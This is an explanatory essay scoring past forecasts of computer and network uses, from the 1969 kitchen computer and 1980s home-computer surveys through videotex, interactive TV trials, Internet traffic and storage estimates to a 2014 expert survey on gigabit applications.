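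The Computer History Museum's *Bytes for Bites* records that nobody bought a Honeywell Kitchen Computer. Keyboard Builders' Digest reports that Neiman Marcus sold none, but that Honeywell made about 20, mostly as display models, and sold a few itself. Over the years the store's Christmas catalogues also offered aeroplanes and his-and-hers submarines, so its advertisement for the computer is a poor guide to what Honeywell expected. The advertisement did draw on a common belief, though: according to the museum, "to store recipes" was for years the standard answer to why anyone would want a computer at home.

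### What buyers expected

Hackaday's *Gift idea from 1969 a kitchen computer* (2022) recalls that, until some time in the 1980s, people agreed that computers would enter the home but not on what they would do there. Besides storing recipes, the usual suggestion was balancing a chequebook. Enthusiasts also expected the computer to teach the children and to control the house, the idea Ken Olsen later said he had been mocking.

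In 1983 the Yankee Group, a market-research firm, surveyed people about these expectations. Baer's *Information Technologies in the Home* reprints the answers of people interested in buying a computer beside those of people who had bought one.

| Use | Interested in buying | Had bought |
|---|---|---|
| Household budgeting and management | 53% | 27% |
| Education | 39% | 41% |
| Games | 21% | 41% |
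| Programming | 12% | 35% |
| Office work at home | 10% | 8% |
| Word processing | 8% | 10% |
| Home banking | 5% | 2% |

People who did not yet own a home computer named budgeting more often than any other use. Owners named budgeting half as often as non-owners did, and games twice as often. Few people in either group named word processing, which was the most common use among adults by the end of the decade.

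Baer compared the microprocessor to the electric motor, which had spread through the home inside blenders, hair dryers and toothbrushes. Ovens and refrigerators were already getting their own chips in the same way, so a household did not need one computer to control them all. He also thought a robot that could vacuum without hitting the furniture was possible in the 1990s, about a decade before such robots sold widely. In a 1992 article in Elon University's collection of predictions, the writer Tom Forester observed that a succession of automated "homes of the future" had "left consumers cold".

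### What owners did

The US Census Bureau first asked about home computers in October 1984, when 8.2% of households had one. Kominski (1988), in *Computer Use in the United States*, reports that 53% of adults in those households used the computer, compared with 74% of children. The Wall Street Journal's *Proportion of Households with Computers Hits 15%* (1991) gives some results of the 1989 survey, and Newburger (1999), in *Computer Use in the United States*, gives those for 1997. The percentages below are shares of people who used a computer at home, and each person could name several uses. A dash means the source gives no figure.

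| Use at home | 1984 | 1989 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: word processing | 33% | 62% | 71% |
| Adults: games | 45% | 44% | 54% |
| Adults: household records | 40% | – | 44% |
| Adults: work for a job | 37% | – | 34% |
| Adults: learning to use the computer | 59% | – | – |
| Children: games | 78% | 84% | 83% |
| Children: schoolwork | 35% | 40% | 56% |

In 1984, adults most commonly used home computers to learn how to use them, and were still finding out what the machines were for.

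The chequebook forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Around two in five adult users kept household records on the computer in both 1984 and 1997, though Baer thought few of them did it very effectively. The education forecast is harder to judge. In 1984, households with school-age children were three times as likely as others to own a computer, which suggests that many parents bought one for their children, but the children mostly played games on it. By 1997, 93% of the children who used a home computer ran educational programs, and games had dropped to second place.

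The stock answers left out work brought home from the office. In surveys during the 1980s, Venkatesh (1996), in *Computers and Other Interactive Technologies for the Home*, found that close to 70% of computer use in his sample was for a job. That is nearly twice the Census figure for 1984, but the Census counted everyone who did any work on the machine, while Venkatesh's figure is work's share of total use, and a few people working every evening can account for much of that use. The habit of working on a home computer seems to have come from the office, since 72% of the adults who did job tasks on one in 1984 also used a computer at work.

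Most forecasters who considered working at home expected it to replace the office. Baer lists several predictions from the 1970s and early 1980s of a large shift to working at home, some of which extrapolated from the petrol prices of 1973 and 1974. Jack Nilles, who had made one of these predictions, estimated in 1984 that there were 20,000 to 100,000 American telecommuters. Baer argued that most people wanted the company of colleagues and would work at home only some of the time. The designers of a new editorial system at the *Los Angeles Times* had let distant reporters file stories by telephone line, but had not expected local reporters to want to write at home. Within about two years, more than 100 reporters were regularly using portable or home computers, though they still wanted their own desks at the office.

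Venkatesh also explains why so few other uses caught on. Home software was primitive, most computers were not connected to anything outside the house, and families were unsure which room to put them in. The video recorder reached the market at about the same time and plugged into a television that families already had and enjoyed. By 1990 it was in 70% to 75% of homes, against about 20% for the computer.

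### The spreadsheet

Offices had a clearer reason to buy computers. Dan Bricklin thought of VisiCalc in 1978, while he was a student at Harvard Business School. His classes worked through tables of costs and profits by hand, and changing one assumption meant recalculating much of the table. Bricklin designed a program to do the recalculation for business people like his classmates, and his friend Bob Frankston wrote the version that went on sale in 1979.

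VisiCalc showed a grid of boxes, each of which could hold a label, a number or a formula that referred to other boxes. When the user changed a number, the program recalculated every box that depended on it. Suppose a manager is planning a year in which sales grow by 10% a month and costs are always 60% of sales. Cutting the growth rate to 5% changes the sales, costs and profit for every month after January, as well as the three totals for the year. On paper the manager has to recalculate all 36 figures and may make a mistake in any of them, but in VisiCalc the manager only has to type the new growth rate.

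VisiCalc made it easy to see how changing one figure would affect the others, and for people who drew up budgets for a living, that could justify the whole price of an Apple II. They could also build the table themselves, without waiting for the company's programmers. Hackaday credits VisiCalc and the word processor WordStar with persuading businesses to buy computers.

Apple expected people to use the Apple II mainly at home, and a 1977 advertisement showed a man using one at a kitchen table. Steve Wozniak, who designed the machine, has recalled that Mike Markkula, Apple's first big investor, wrote a chequebook program for it, grew tired of waiting for the program to load from cassette tape, and asked for a disk drive. VisiCalc needed a disk drive to be practical, so a device requested for a household program also served the business users who turned out to be the main market.

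People who spent their days recalculating tables were best placed to foresee the spreadsheet, and few of them worked for computer makers. Apple did not need to foresee it, because it published enough technical detail for outsiders to write programs for the Apple II. Bricklin used an Apple II because his publisher lent him one. By 1981 computer makers had learned the value of outside software, and IBM had VisiCalc ready for the launch of its personal computer.

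### Fourteen uses forecast in 1982

A much more careful forecast covered home banking, shopping and news on a screen. The US National Science Foundation paid the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, $226,000 to study two technologies. Teletext sent pages of text one way, usually with a television signal. Videotex worked two ways over a telephone line or cable, so the user could ask for a page or send an order. *Teletext and videotex in the United States* (Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues, 1982) described how an American home might use both technologies in 1998.

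Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* quotes many of these predictions, and Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reported the ones about education when the study came out. Together they describe fourteen predicted uses. Newburger's survey, from October 1997, is close enough to the target date to score them. In the table below, an online use is right if at least a third of the 28 million adults who used the internet at home reported it in 1997. Any other use is right if at least a third of the 56 million adults who used a home computer reported it. A use that became common later is "right but late".

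| Use forecast for 1998 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sending messages | 81% of adults online at home used e-mail in 1997 | Right |
| Finding information | 80% looked up government, business, health or education information | Right |
| News on chosen topics | 50% looked up news, weather or sport | Right |
| Basic computing | 71% of adults using a home computer did word processing | Right |
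| Working from home | 34% of them worked at home on it | Right |
| Shopping | 15% of adults online at home in 1997 | Right but late |
| Banking | Common from the 2000s | Right but late |
| Music and video on demand | Common from the 2000s and 2010s | Right but late |
| Groups based on shared interests | 19% used chat rooms and 17% newsgroups in 1997 | Right but late |
| Monitoring the home remotely | Cameras and alarms, mostly from the 2010s | Right but late |
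| Electronic schooling in place of much ordinary school | 4% of adults online at home took courses, and children still go to school | Wrong |
| Voting from home | Rare in the United States | Wrong |
| Voters assembling their own slates of candidates, ending the two-party system | The two parties remain | Wrong |
| A computer that reorders groceries unasked | Regular deliveries exist, but few computers choose the shopping | Wrong |

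Five of the fourteen forecasts had come true on time, a precision of 36%. Counting the five that came true late raises it to 71%.

The same survey can be used to measure recall, the share of important uses that the forecast covered, because the forecasters had no hand in its list of uses. Seven uses passed the one-third mark in 1997: word processing, games, e-mail, household records, work, information and news. On a generous reading, in which "basic computing" includes both word processing and household records, the forecast covers six of them, or 86%. Otherwise it covers four, or 57%. Games are missing from both accounts of the study, although the book itself may well have included them under computing.

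This is a good forecast of uses by either reading, but the numbers make it look somewhat better than it was. Pew's writer was choosing from a 314-page book 32 years later, and naturally picked passages that would strike a modern reader. The threshold is also lenient. Only about 14% of American adults used the internet at home in 1997, so none of the fourteen uses had reached a third of all adults.

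Walton reported the study's best estimate that close to 40% of households could be using teletext by the early 1990s, but use in the United States never came near that. Whether videotex also failed depends on the definition. According to Library Systems Newsletter's *Videotex interest remains high* (1982), the study also used the word for any system that brings electronic information into the home, including dial-up computer services such as CompuServe. By that definition the Web is videotex, though that would not have helped anyone who had invested in the special terminals.

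One reason for the delay was that most home computers had no modem, the device that connects a computer to a telephone line, so their owners could not bank or shop from home. Baer reports that only 7% of the home computers sold in 1983 had a modem, and he expected more than half of those sold in 1988 to have one. In October 1993, 38.5% of people with a computer at home had a fax or modem in it, according to NCES's *Digest of Education Statistics* (1996).

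### Videotex in Miami and in France

Two newspaper companies tested the forecast by launching commercial services. Knight-Ridder opened a videotex service called Viewtron in the Miami area in 1983, and Times Mirror opened Gateway in Orange County, California, in 1984. Gateway offered banking, ticket ordering, travel booking and shopping, much as the 1982 study had described. Both services closed in 1986 with heavy losses.

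Pew blames the failure of videotex in America on slow connections and the lack of common standards. Speed cannot be the main reason, because videotex succeeded in France at about the same speed. In the early 1980s, France's state telephone administration began lending subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, for free. It wanted to replace the printed telephone directory, which most households needed whether or not they cared about computers. By the early 1990s there were about six million terminals.

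Standards are a better explanation. Library Systems Newsletter reported that at a 1982 conference in New York, supporters of the British format wanted the market to choose, while most other participants wanted the American regulator to set two or three standards. One of those who wanted the regulator to act warned that until then there would be "nothing but local area trials". In France, one administration chose the format, supplied the terminals and ran the network. From 1984 it also charged for many services by the minute on the telephone bill and passed part of the money to the companies providing them, so people could try those services without subscribing. Viewtron customers had to obtain a special terminal and pay for a service that few other people used.

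French users surprised Minitel's planners by using their terminals to chat. In the early 1980s users of Gretel, an experimental service run by a Strasbourg newspaper, started sending one another messages. In the usual account, they took over a function meant for helping customers. Other services copied it, and live chat, much of it sexual, became one of Minitel's main uses and a large source of income for the companies that ran the services, including newspapers. The directory, which the administration had planned as a main use, also remained popular.

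American customers had similar tastes. People did eventually use computers for recipes, but largely to exchange them with strangers. Baer noted in the mid-1980s that electronic bulletin boards for film reviews, recipes and dating had "proved very popular" on videotex services around the country.

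## Bandwidth from cable television trials to streaming, 1990 to 2025

Viewtron and Gateway had offered shopping, banking and news as pages of text. In the early 1990s American telephone and cable companies planned to offer much the same services through the television set, with films as the main attraction. Films needed far faster lines than text, and the companies began to build these lines.

### Films on demand

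An ordinary cable channel sends the same stream to everybody. With video on demand, each viewer chooses when to start and pause a film, so every household watching needs its own stream. That takes a fast line into each home and a central store that can play thousands of films at once.

According to Kim's *Deconstructing Interactive TV Networks* (1999), telephone companies at one point in the early 1990s had 28 applications to carry video pending before the American regulator. The telephone and cable industries both thought interactive television was a more concrete plan for the "information superhighway" than the Internet, whose growth looked anarchic. Bell Atlantic, a regional telephone company, announced its project in 1992. It sent films over existing telephone wires using ADSL, which carries much more data to the home than from it, and in 1995 it offered the service to about 1,000 households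 in Virginia. It also planned a network with 384 digital channels in New Jersey, but this ended up as an ordinary cable service.

Bell Atlantic's head, Ray Smith, predicted in 1995 that within five years viewers would "cherry-pick programs and shows when they want to". Viewers did come to watch this way, but about a decade later than he predicted. ADSL spread to millions of homes, mostly because people wanted faster Internet access.

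### Time Warner's trial in Orlando

The most ambitious trial was Time Warner's Full Service Network, in the suburbs of Orlando, Florida. Time Warner's head, Gerald Levin, announced it in January 1993 and planned to open it in April 1994. Engineers had to invent most of the parts, and the public demonstration did not take place until 14 December. Next TV's *Orlando Revisited* describes Levin on a hotel stage ordering two films, pausing both, buying a pair of Bugs Bunny caps and playing gin rummy with a family elsewhere in the area. The engineers could have switched from the live network to a recording, but they did not need to.

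The trial grew slowly. Kotelly (1995) reported in *Time Warner delivers full-service video network* that the network had begun with six homes. According to Kim, it had 62 homes in June 1995 and reached the planned 4,000 only around the middle of 1996.

The films were on central disks, and half a terabyte of storage took up half a room. Each home had a box that was built from a cable converter and a powerful computer workstation and cost about $4,500. If a household paid $4 a film (an invented price), it would have to order 1,125 films to cover the box alone.

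Customers could order films and pizza, play games against their neighbours, shop from catalogues, check their bank accounts and read local news. In Next TV's *FSN's Digital Legacy, 10 Years Later* (2004), a former executive of the Time Warner division that wrote much of the software recalled that films on demand were the "clear winner". Postage stamps were reportedly the most popular thing to buy.

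Time Warner never disclosed the cost. Press estimates ran from $300 million to $500 million, or $75,000 to $125,000 per household, although much of the money went into developing equipment the company could reuse. *Time*, which the company owned, called the trial "the most expensive pizza delivery system ever invented". While the trial was running, the analyst Mark Stahlman put the cost at $15,000 per subscriber (The Moscow Times, *Infobahn Still a Distant Prospect*). Forrester Research estimated in late 1994 that a typical cable company could introduce interactive television for about $1,200 per household (Florida Trend, *Business Beat*). Time Warner announced the end of the trial in April 1997.

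People who worked on the trial think that verdict is unfair, and later figures partly support them. According to Higham's *Public's appetite for digital TV gives taste of interactive future*, Time Warner later ordered a million simpler boxes at about $400 each and planned a $5 billion rebuilding of its cable networks. By 2004 it had 1.4 million subscribers to films and programmes on demand, who used the service an average of 24 times a month, and 3.7 million high-speed Internet customers.

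Nearly everything on the Orlando menu is now common, so it was a very good list of uses, but people came to do most of these things over the Internet. Kim attributes this to how the companies organised their networks. Time Warner decided which services customers could have on the Orlando network, and outsiders needed a contract to offer one, whereas anyone could publish a page on the Internet that every user could open. Next TV reports that producers found this more attractive than writing for a closed system with 4,000 homes. Apple had similarly gained VisiCalc by letting outsiders write software for its machine.

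### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

As interest moved to the Internet, companies needed to know how much data it would carry. Planners could forecast this without foreseeing what people would use the Internet for, but in the late 1990s many of them got the volume wrong.

The usual claim was that Internet traffic doubled every three months, or every 100 days. According to a message in NANOG's *off-topic* (2010), a discussion among network engineers, the US Department of Commerce published the 100-day figure in April 1998 and credited it to UUNET, one of the largest operators of the Internet's main long-distance lines. In the same discussion, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about capacity, not traffic, and only about their own network. People who repeated the claim left out both qualifications.

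Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found much slower growth in their 1998 paper *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. Most companies kept their traffic secret, so the two researchers had to work from partial data. They started with the public exchange points, where networks hand data to one another, which carried about 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. They guessed that half of all traffic stayed within a single company's network and that 40% of the rest crossed at private connections. That left 30% for the public exchanges, so the total was about 4,000 terabytes a month.

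They also checked this number by estimating how much traffic users would generate. About 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and receiving 5,000 bits a second, would generate roughly 1,000 terabytes, and offices should generate at least as much. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, a wide margin, but the growth rates in dispute differed by far more. Coffman and Odlyzko concluded that traffic had doubled each year in the early 1990s, had grown about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 together, and had then gone back to doubling each year.

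The claim that traffic doubled every three months had once been true, but Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows that it could not have stayed true. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17-million-fold in six years. The main American lines carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years of such growth would have given each of 500 million users a stream of about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

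Odlyzko also reported that the Swiss university network tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States in December 1998. Traffic grew faster for a short time and then went back to roughly doubling each year. Users evidently needed time to find more things to do with the link.

### The unlit fibre

Telephone companies and their investors planned for the faster growth. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told analysts that the US supply of optical fibre could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. According to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, companies around the world had spent $35 billion laying 100 million miles of fibre in two years. Prices then collapsed, and a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001.

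Fibre carries no data until someone "lights" it by attaching equipment at both ends. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that 95% of the new cable was dark, often only yards from the homes and offices it was meant to serve. The companies had run out of money before they built the last connections, the most important complement to the fibre.

The 95% figure is doubtful. The trade-press article *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) traced a similar number to a Merrill Lynch study, which found that American networks used an average of 3% of their active capacity and estimated that carriers had lit 35% of their fibre. The other 97% of active capacity was not necessarily useless, because engineers build networks for the busiest moments.

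Fibre makers then overestimated demand. OFS Fitel, for example, took Merrill Lynch's newer estimate that networks used 10.7% of their capacity on average, assumed that peaks were ten times the average, and concluded that networks would need 107% of their capacity at busy times. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which gives 54% to 64%. The president of the Telecommunications Industry Association warned, wrongly, that by 2003 some people would pick up the phone and hear no dial tone.

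The glut ruined investors but left cheap lines for later users. One transatlantic cable that cost $850 million to build sold for $18 million, according to Odlyzko's *Internet economics, Internet evolution, and misleading networking myths*.

### Paying for connection

Even after the Orlando trial, the cable and telephone companies both still expected to use the capacity to sell "content", meaning films, music, sport and news that professionals make for large audiences. In *Content is Not King*, Odlyzko (2001) argued against them using figures on what people had paid for. In 1997 the American telephone industry took in $256.1 billion, compared with $63.0 billion for the motion picture industry and $58.3 billion for the postal service.

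The comparison makes Odlyzko's argument look a little stronger than it is. Households spent $133.5 billion on content of all kinds in 1997 and only $85.4 billion on telephone service, because businesses paid most of the telephone bill. Odlyzko replied that content companies must spend much of their income on making the content, while almost all of a telephone company's income pays for carrying calls. That is a good answer for someone deciding what would pay for a network, but it does not show that people at home valued calls more than films and newspapers.

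His older examples are stronger because both services shared customers or a network. In 1832, newspapers made up as much as 95% of the weight of the American mail but brought in no more than 15% of the revenue, with letters providing the rest. In Budapest around 1900, a service that read news and played music over the telephone cost 18 forints a year, while an ordinary telephone line cost 150.

Odlyzko argued that the volume of traffic on the Internet was again a poor guide to its value. Web pages took up about 20 times as many bytes as email, but people who had to choose between them kept email, which had also been the ARPANET's great surprise. He thought network companies were wasting the huge sums they were spending on content. He worked for a telephone company, but most of the industry was doing the opposite of what he advised.

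### Text messages and mobile web pages

Odlyzko found another example in mobile phones. Phone companies had promoted WAP, a system for showing simple web pages on a phone's small screen, but it disappointed them. Meanwhile their customers took up SMS, which sends short typed messages between phones. The number of messages sent in Britain rose from 159 million in the second quarter of 1999 to 1.42 billion in the same quarter of 2000. Odlyzko wrote that nobody should have been surprised, since SMS connected people and WAP delivered content.

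This explains the success of texting better than the failure of WAP. Texting worked on phones people already owned, and a sender needed only a friend with a phone. Mobile web pages needed a readable screen, a fast connection and sites designed for phones, and few people had any of these in 2000. Once smartphones supplied them, people did read web pages on their phones, so WAP's failure was not simply due to a lack of interest in content on a phone. AppLogic Networks' *The Internet Phenomena Report* (2025) found that 65% of mobile subscribers did some general web browsing on a given day.

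### Napster and YouTube

In 1999 Shawn Fanning, a student in Boston, released Napster, a program for sharing music. A central computer listed which users had which songs, and the songs passed directly between users' computers. Neither the record companies nor the network companies had planned anything like it. Most of the copying was illegal, and Napster shut down its service in 2001 after losing in court.

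Odlyzko expected people to fill their growing disks with pictures and video and to exchange them with programs like Napster. He thought such programs might become more important than the Web, but they did not. Peer-to-peer sharing, in which users' computers exchange files directly, was already a small part of traffic when AppLogic Networks reported another significant decline for 2024.

Odlyzko was closer in *Finding a voice*, an essay from the years after the telecom crash. He wrote that video systems should let people load, edit and distribute their own clips, and that the most important new services would probably not come from the established telephone companies. YouTube, which opened in 2005, fit this description. Its three founders came from the payments company PayPal and have said they first thought of it as a video dating site. Odlyzko's main miss was the size of the audience. He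 pictured a grandmother watching a clip of a new baby, but YouTube also let strangers watch, and some amateurs attracted more viewers than television programmes.

### What the Internet carries now

AppLogic Networks, which sells network management software, measures traffic from tens of millions of its customers' subscribers. The table gives its 2024 figures. The percentages are the share of households or mobile subscribers whose devices used a service on an average day, and the amounts are megabytes per day for each household or subscriber that used it.

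| Service | Households | Data per household | Mobile subscribers | Data per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 66% | 1,600 MB | 8% | 20 MB |
| YouTube | 88% | 1,500 MB | 72% | 89 MB |
| Facebook | 90% | 577 MB | 77% | 137 MB |
| TikTok | 64% | 490 MB | 37% | 35 MB |
| Facebook Messenger | 80% | 31 MB | 64% | 1 MB |
| WhatsApp | 80% | 15 MB | 80% | 43 MB |

Video is the largest category, and YouTube alone accounts for more than 10% of the total. Messaging uses very little, although more households use WhatsApp than Netflix. A household on Netflix moves about 100 times as much data as one on WhatsApp, the same pattern as newspapers and letters in 1832. The percentages overstate deliberate use a little, because phones also contact these services in the background.

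AI assistants reached up to 7% of households and 4% of mobile subscribers during 2024. Their traffic has since grown by 90% on fixed networks and 80% on mobile ones but remains a small share of the total, according to AppLogic Networks' *The 2026 Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2026). Judging AI's importance by its traffic would repeat the mistake Odlyzko warned against.

### Scoring Odlyzko's forecasts

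Odlyzko's specific forecasts did worse than his general argument. In 2001 he told readers to "say good-bye to all those plans for financing the Internet through advertising". He reasoned that Americans spent more on telephones than companies spent on all advertising, so advertising could support some services but never a network as large as the telephone system. In 2025 Google sold more than $280 billion of advertising worldwide and Meta more than $180 billion. American prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the two companies' advertising comes to at least $230 billion in 1997 dollars, nearly as much as the American telephone industry earned that year.

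Advertising therefore pays for search, social networks and much of online video, far more than he expected. But households and businesses still pay for most of the network through monthly bills, as he said they would have to, although Google and Meta now pay for some undersea cables. Sergey Brin and Larry Page also doubted advertising. In 1998, the year they founded Google, they wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

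Odlyzko did better on third-generation (3G) mobile networks. The industry planned to sell Internet access and content on them, while he expected them to carry mostly voice calls until a fourth generation arrived. The network equipment maker Ericsson found that data overtook voice on the world's mobile networks in December 2009, the month the first fourth-generation networks opened, so he was right for most of the decade. He was wrong about how far the change would go. A minute of an uncompressed telephone call takes up about one megabyte, so a Facebook user's 137 megabytes a day on a phone equal more than two hours of calls. Calls remained the carriers' main source of income for some years after 2009.

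Odlyzko's forecast about streaming was the worst of the three. In *Content versus connectivity and the persistent mirage of real-time streaming multimedia*, a set of slides from the early 2000s, he predicted that video sent as the viewer watched would not dominate the Internet. He expected people to download a whole film quickly, store it and play it later, as Napster's users did with songs. Disk capacity was growing as fast as network capacity, and streaming was too small to notice in the University of Wisconsin's traffic. He repeated the forecast in 2007, when YouTube was two years old.

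Streaming now dominates by volume. This forecast was about volume, so Odlyzko cannot rely on his usual defence that his argument concerned value. He was partly right about the method, since Netflix and YouTube send video in short pieces before the viewer needs them. But viewers rarely keep the file, and live events cannot be sent early. The ten busiest days for American networks in 2024 all coincided with live streams, nine of American football games and one of a boxing match on Netflix.

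It has become hard to test whether people still pay more to reach each other than for content. Mobile operators worldwide take in more than $1 trillion a year, far more than Netflix's roughly $45 billion. But telephone bills in 1997 were almost entirely for conversations. A mobile bill now covers calls, messages, web pages and video, often at a flat price, so nobody can tell from it which of these the customer is paying for.

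## Storage, gigabit lines and the 2014 expert survey

Odlyzko expected people to fill their growing disks with pictures, video and music. Michael Lesk, a computer scientist at Bellcore, doubted that people could produce enough to fill them. His 1997 paper *How Much Information Is There In the World?* estimated how much people write, say, film and photograph, and compared the total with the capacity of the disks and tapes manufacturers expected to sell.

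Most of Lesk's figures multiply a count by a typical size. The Library of Congress has about 20 million books, and at one megabyte each their text comes to 20 terabytes. Its films, maps, photographs and recordings bring the total to about 3,000 terabytes, or 3 petabytes. Americans talked on the telephone for about 10 trillion minutes a year, which would take up roughly 4,000 petabytes as digital sound. He gave 520 petabytes for photographs, but 52 billion a year at 10 kilobytes each come to 520 terabytes. The error makes little difference because telephone calls made up most of the total.

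One forecast put 1998 sales of magnetic tape at 10,000 petabytes. Lesk concluded that by about 2000 people would be able to save everything. Soon afterwards, disks and tapes would have room for more than people produced, and most of them would have to store computer-generated data. No one would ever look at the typical piece of information, so the hard part would be selecting and searching. Google, founded in 1998, built a very profitable business on search.

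### A lifetime on one disk

Lesk also calculated that the average American would read and hear about six gigabytes of text in 70 years. Shops already sold 23-gigabyte disks. A wearable device could record all of that text once speech recognition was good enough.

Gordon Bell, the engineer who had bet on videophones, tried something like this on himself in a Microsoft project called MyLifeBits. He scanned his papers and saved his email, telephone calls and every web page he visited. According to CIO's *Lifelogging is dead (for now)* (2016), he also wore a camera that took a picture every 30 seconds. In *Challenges in using lifetime personal information stores* (2004), Bell, Gemmell and Lueder predicted that within five years a personal computer with a terabyte disk would be able to store everything its owner read, wrote and heard.

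Terabyte disks went on sale in 2007, so the capacity forecast was right. In *MyLifeBits*, a later progress report, Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006) pointed out that a terabyte spread over 80 years allows about one gigabyte a month. Bell was adding half a gigabyte a month, not counting video.

Video upset the calculation. In November 2005 Bell's collection had 245,371 items and took up 107.6 gigabytes. Its 1,303 video files were about 0.5% of the items but took up 57% of the space, while the text of 97,271 emails took up 0.3 gigabytes. When the team tried recording television programmes that somebody might want to watch, they quickly accumulated nearly two terabytes.

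Finding a use for the collection was harder than storing it. Bell sometimes needed it, for example to identify a tile from an old home renovation. But the team found that people could not remember most of what such a collection contained and would never search for what they had forgotten. They decided that "a killer app is the screen saver", which showed old photographs and video clips at random.

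According to Bell's account for the Morgan Library & Museum, the project stopped in 2007 because Microsoft's product plans had changed. He later gave up recording his life altogether. MIT Technology Review's *Life Logging Is Dead, Long Live Life Logging* quotes him, at 81, as saying it "wasn't something that was bringing a lot of value to my life". He thought smartphones now did the job for most people. Phones do hold years of photographs, messages and locations, so Bell was largely right about what people would keep, but he was wrong to expect them to want a complete record.

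### What filled the disks

The best inventory of the world's storage, Hilbert and López's *The world's technological capacity to store, communicate, and compute information* (2011), covers 1986 to 2007. It estimated that people could store 2.6 exabytes in 1986 (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes) and 290 exabytes in 2007. Hilbert's *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information* (2014) broke the totals down by type of content.

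| Share of stored information | 1986 | 1993 | 2000 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 58% | 82% | 70% | 59% |
| Still images | 14% | 4% | 7% | 15% |
| Audio | 28% | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| Text, including databases | 0.2% | 1% | 9% | 20% |

Video's share of stored information was almost the same in 2007 as in 1986, although video had moved from cassettes to DVDs and hard disks. Lesk had left home videotapes out of his count because many only duplicated television broadcasts. By Hilbert's figures, videotape was the world's largest store of information in 1986 and still held 72% of the total in 2000.

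Lesk was estimating how much distinct information existed, while Hilbert and López counted all storage space, including space that held copies or was empty. Copies take up much of that space. UC Berkeley (2000) put the new information stored on personal computers' disks each year at between 7,660 and 766,000 terabytes. The range is probably so wide because most disks held copies of the same programs.

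Lesk's forecast that machine-made data would fill most storage had not come true by 2007, because people produced much more video and many more photographs than he had allowed for. The physicist Philip Morrison made a similar bet in the Long Now Foundation's *Responses to How Much Information Is There In the World?*, and he was also wrong. He expected most of the petabytes to be payment records, face recognition, and recorded talk and gestures. The growth of text does include many machine records, though Hilbert had to infer what was on the disks from Internet traffic. Financial and credit card companies threw away 80% to 90% of the data they generated, so much of the machine output that Lesk and Morrison expected existed but was never stored.

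No comparable inventory covers the years since. By 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Racing Toward Yottabyte Information*, the world was creating more than 16,000 exabytes of data a year but could store only a fraction of it.

### Copies of the Web

Cheap storage also made it possible to keep copies of the Web. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, began saving web pages in 1996 so that people could still read them after they went offline. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, collected billions of pages and let anyone download them for free. Its founder wanted researchers and small companies to have the kind of data that only large search companies then had.

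The most important use of Common Crawl turned out to be training AI. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes, which would have fitted on the terabyte disk that Bell had planned for the records of his life. The filtered text made up about 60% of the model's training mix.

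Lesk came fairly close, predicting that "computer memory will be mostly for other computers" and that programs would have to judge which information deserved a person's attention. He did not predict that programs would learn to write by reading that information. He also wrote that lawyers and economists would have to arrange payments that encouraged people to use one another's work. They had not arranged this when AI developers started using web archives, and many authors and publishers have since sued.

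Bell and the web archivists followed the same rule. Gemmell and colleagues wrote that nobody can predict which old bill or web page they will need, so "the easiest and safest thing is to simply keep it all". Bell benefited little because only he could look for uses of his archive, whereas anyone could look for uses of Common Crawl, much as anyone could write programs for the Apple II.

### What the experts expected by 2025

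Pew Research Center's *Killer Apps in the Gigabit Age* (2014) reports a survey, begun in late 2013 with Elon University, on whether "new, distinctive, and uniquely compelling" applications would take advantage of greater bandwidth in the United States by 2025. Of the 1,464 people who answered, 86% said yes and 14% said no.

A gigabit line carries 1,000 megabits a second. In early 2014 the average American connection ran at 10.5 megabits a second, according to Elon University's *The 2014 Survey* (2014). People in two American communities that already had gigabit service found it "hard to know what to do with it".

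The respondents were not a random sample. The organisers invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public, and about one in eight answered this question. A third of them gave their main area of interest as "other", Pew Research Center records. The organisers grouped the written answers into seven themes, and four of these named uses:

- lifelike meetings at a distance, or telepresence
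- augmented reality, which adds information to what a person sees, and virtual reality
- devices that constantly collect personal information, including life-logging
- changes in medicine and education

Each theme covered both modest and ambitious predictions, so the table scores ten of these separately. Telepresence, for example, included both ordinary video meetings and holograms of colleagues.

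| Forecast for 2025 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Video meetings replace some travel | Hundreds of millions of regular users since 2020 | Right |
| Distant people seem to be in the room | A few expensive systems for offices | Wrong |
| Virtual reality becomes a common place to play and meet | Usually fewer than 10 million headsets sold a year worldwide | Wrong |
| Augmented reality becomes part of daily life | Phone games and camera filters, but few glasses with displays | Partly right |
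| Devices monitor their wearers' health | About a third of American adults wore one by 2022 | Right |
| People film their whole lives | Rare | Wrong |
| Patients consult doctors remotely | About a quarter of patients in Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, did so in 2023 | Right |
| Surgeons operate from a distance | Rare, though surgeons often use robots in the same room | Wrong |
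| Students take courses online | About half of American college students took at least one in 2023 | Right |
| Online classes match real ones | Schools taught online in 2020 and 2021, then mostly went back | Wrong |

Four of the ten forecasts came true, a precision of 40%, or 50% if augmented reality counts. Scoring only the broad themes would give a much higher figure.

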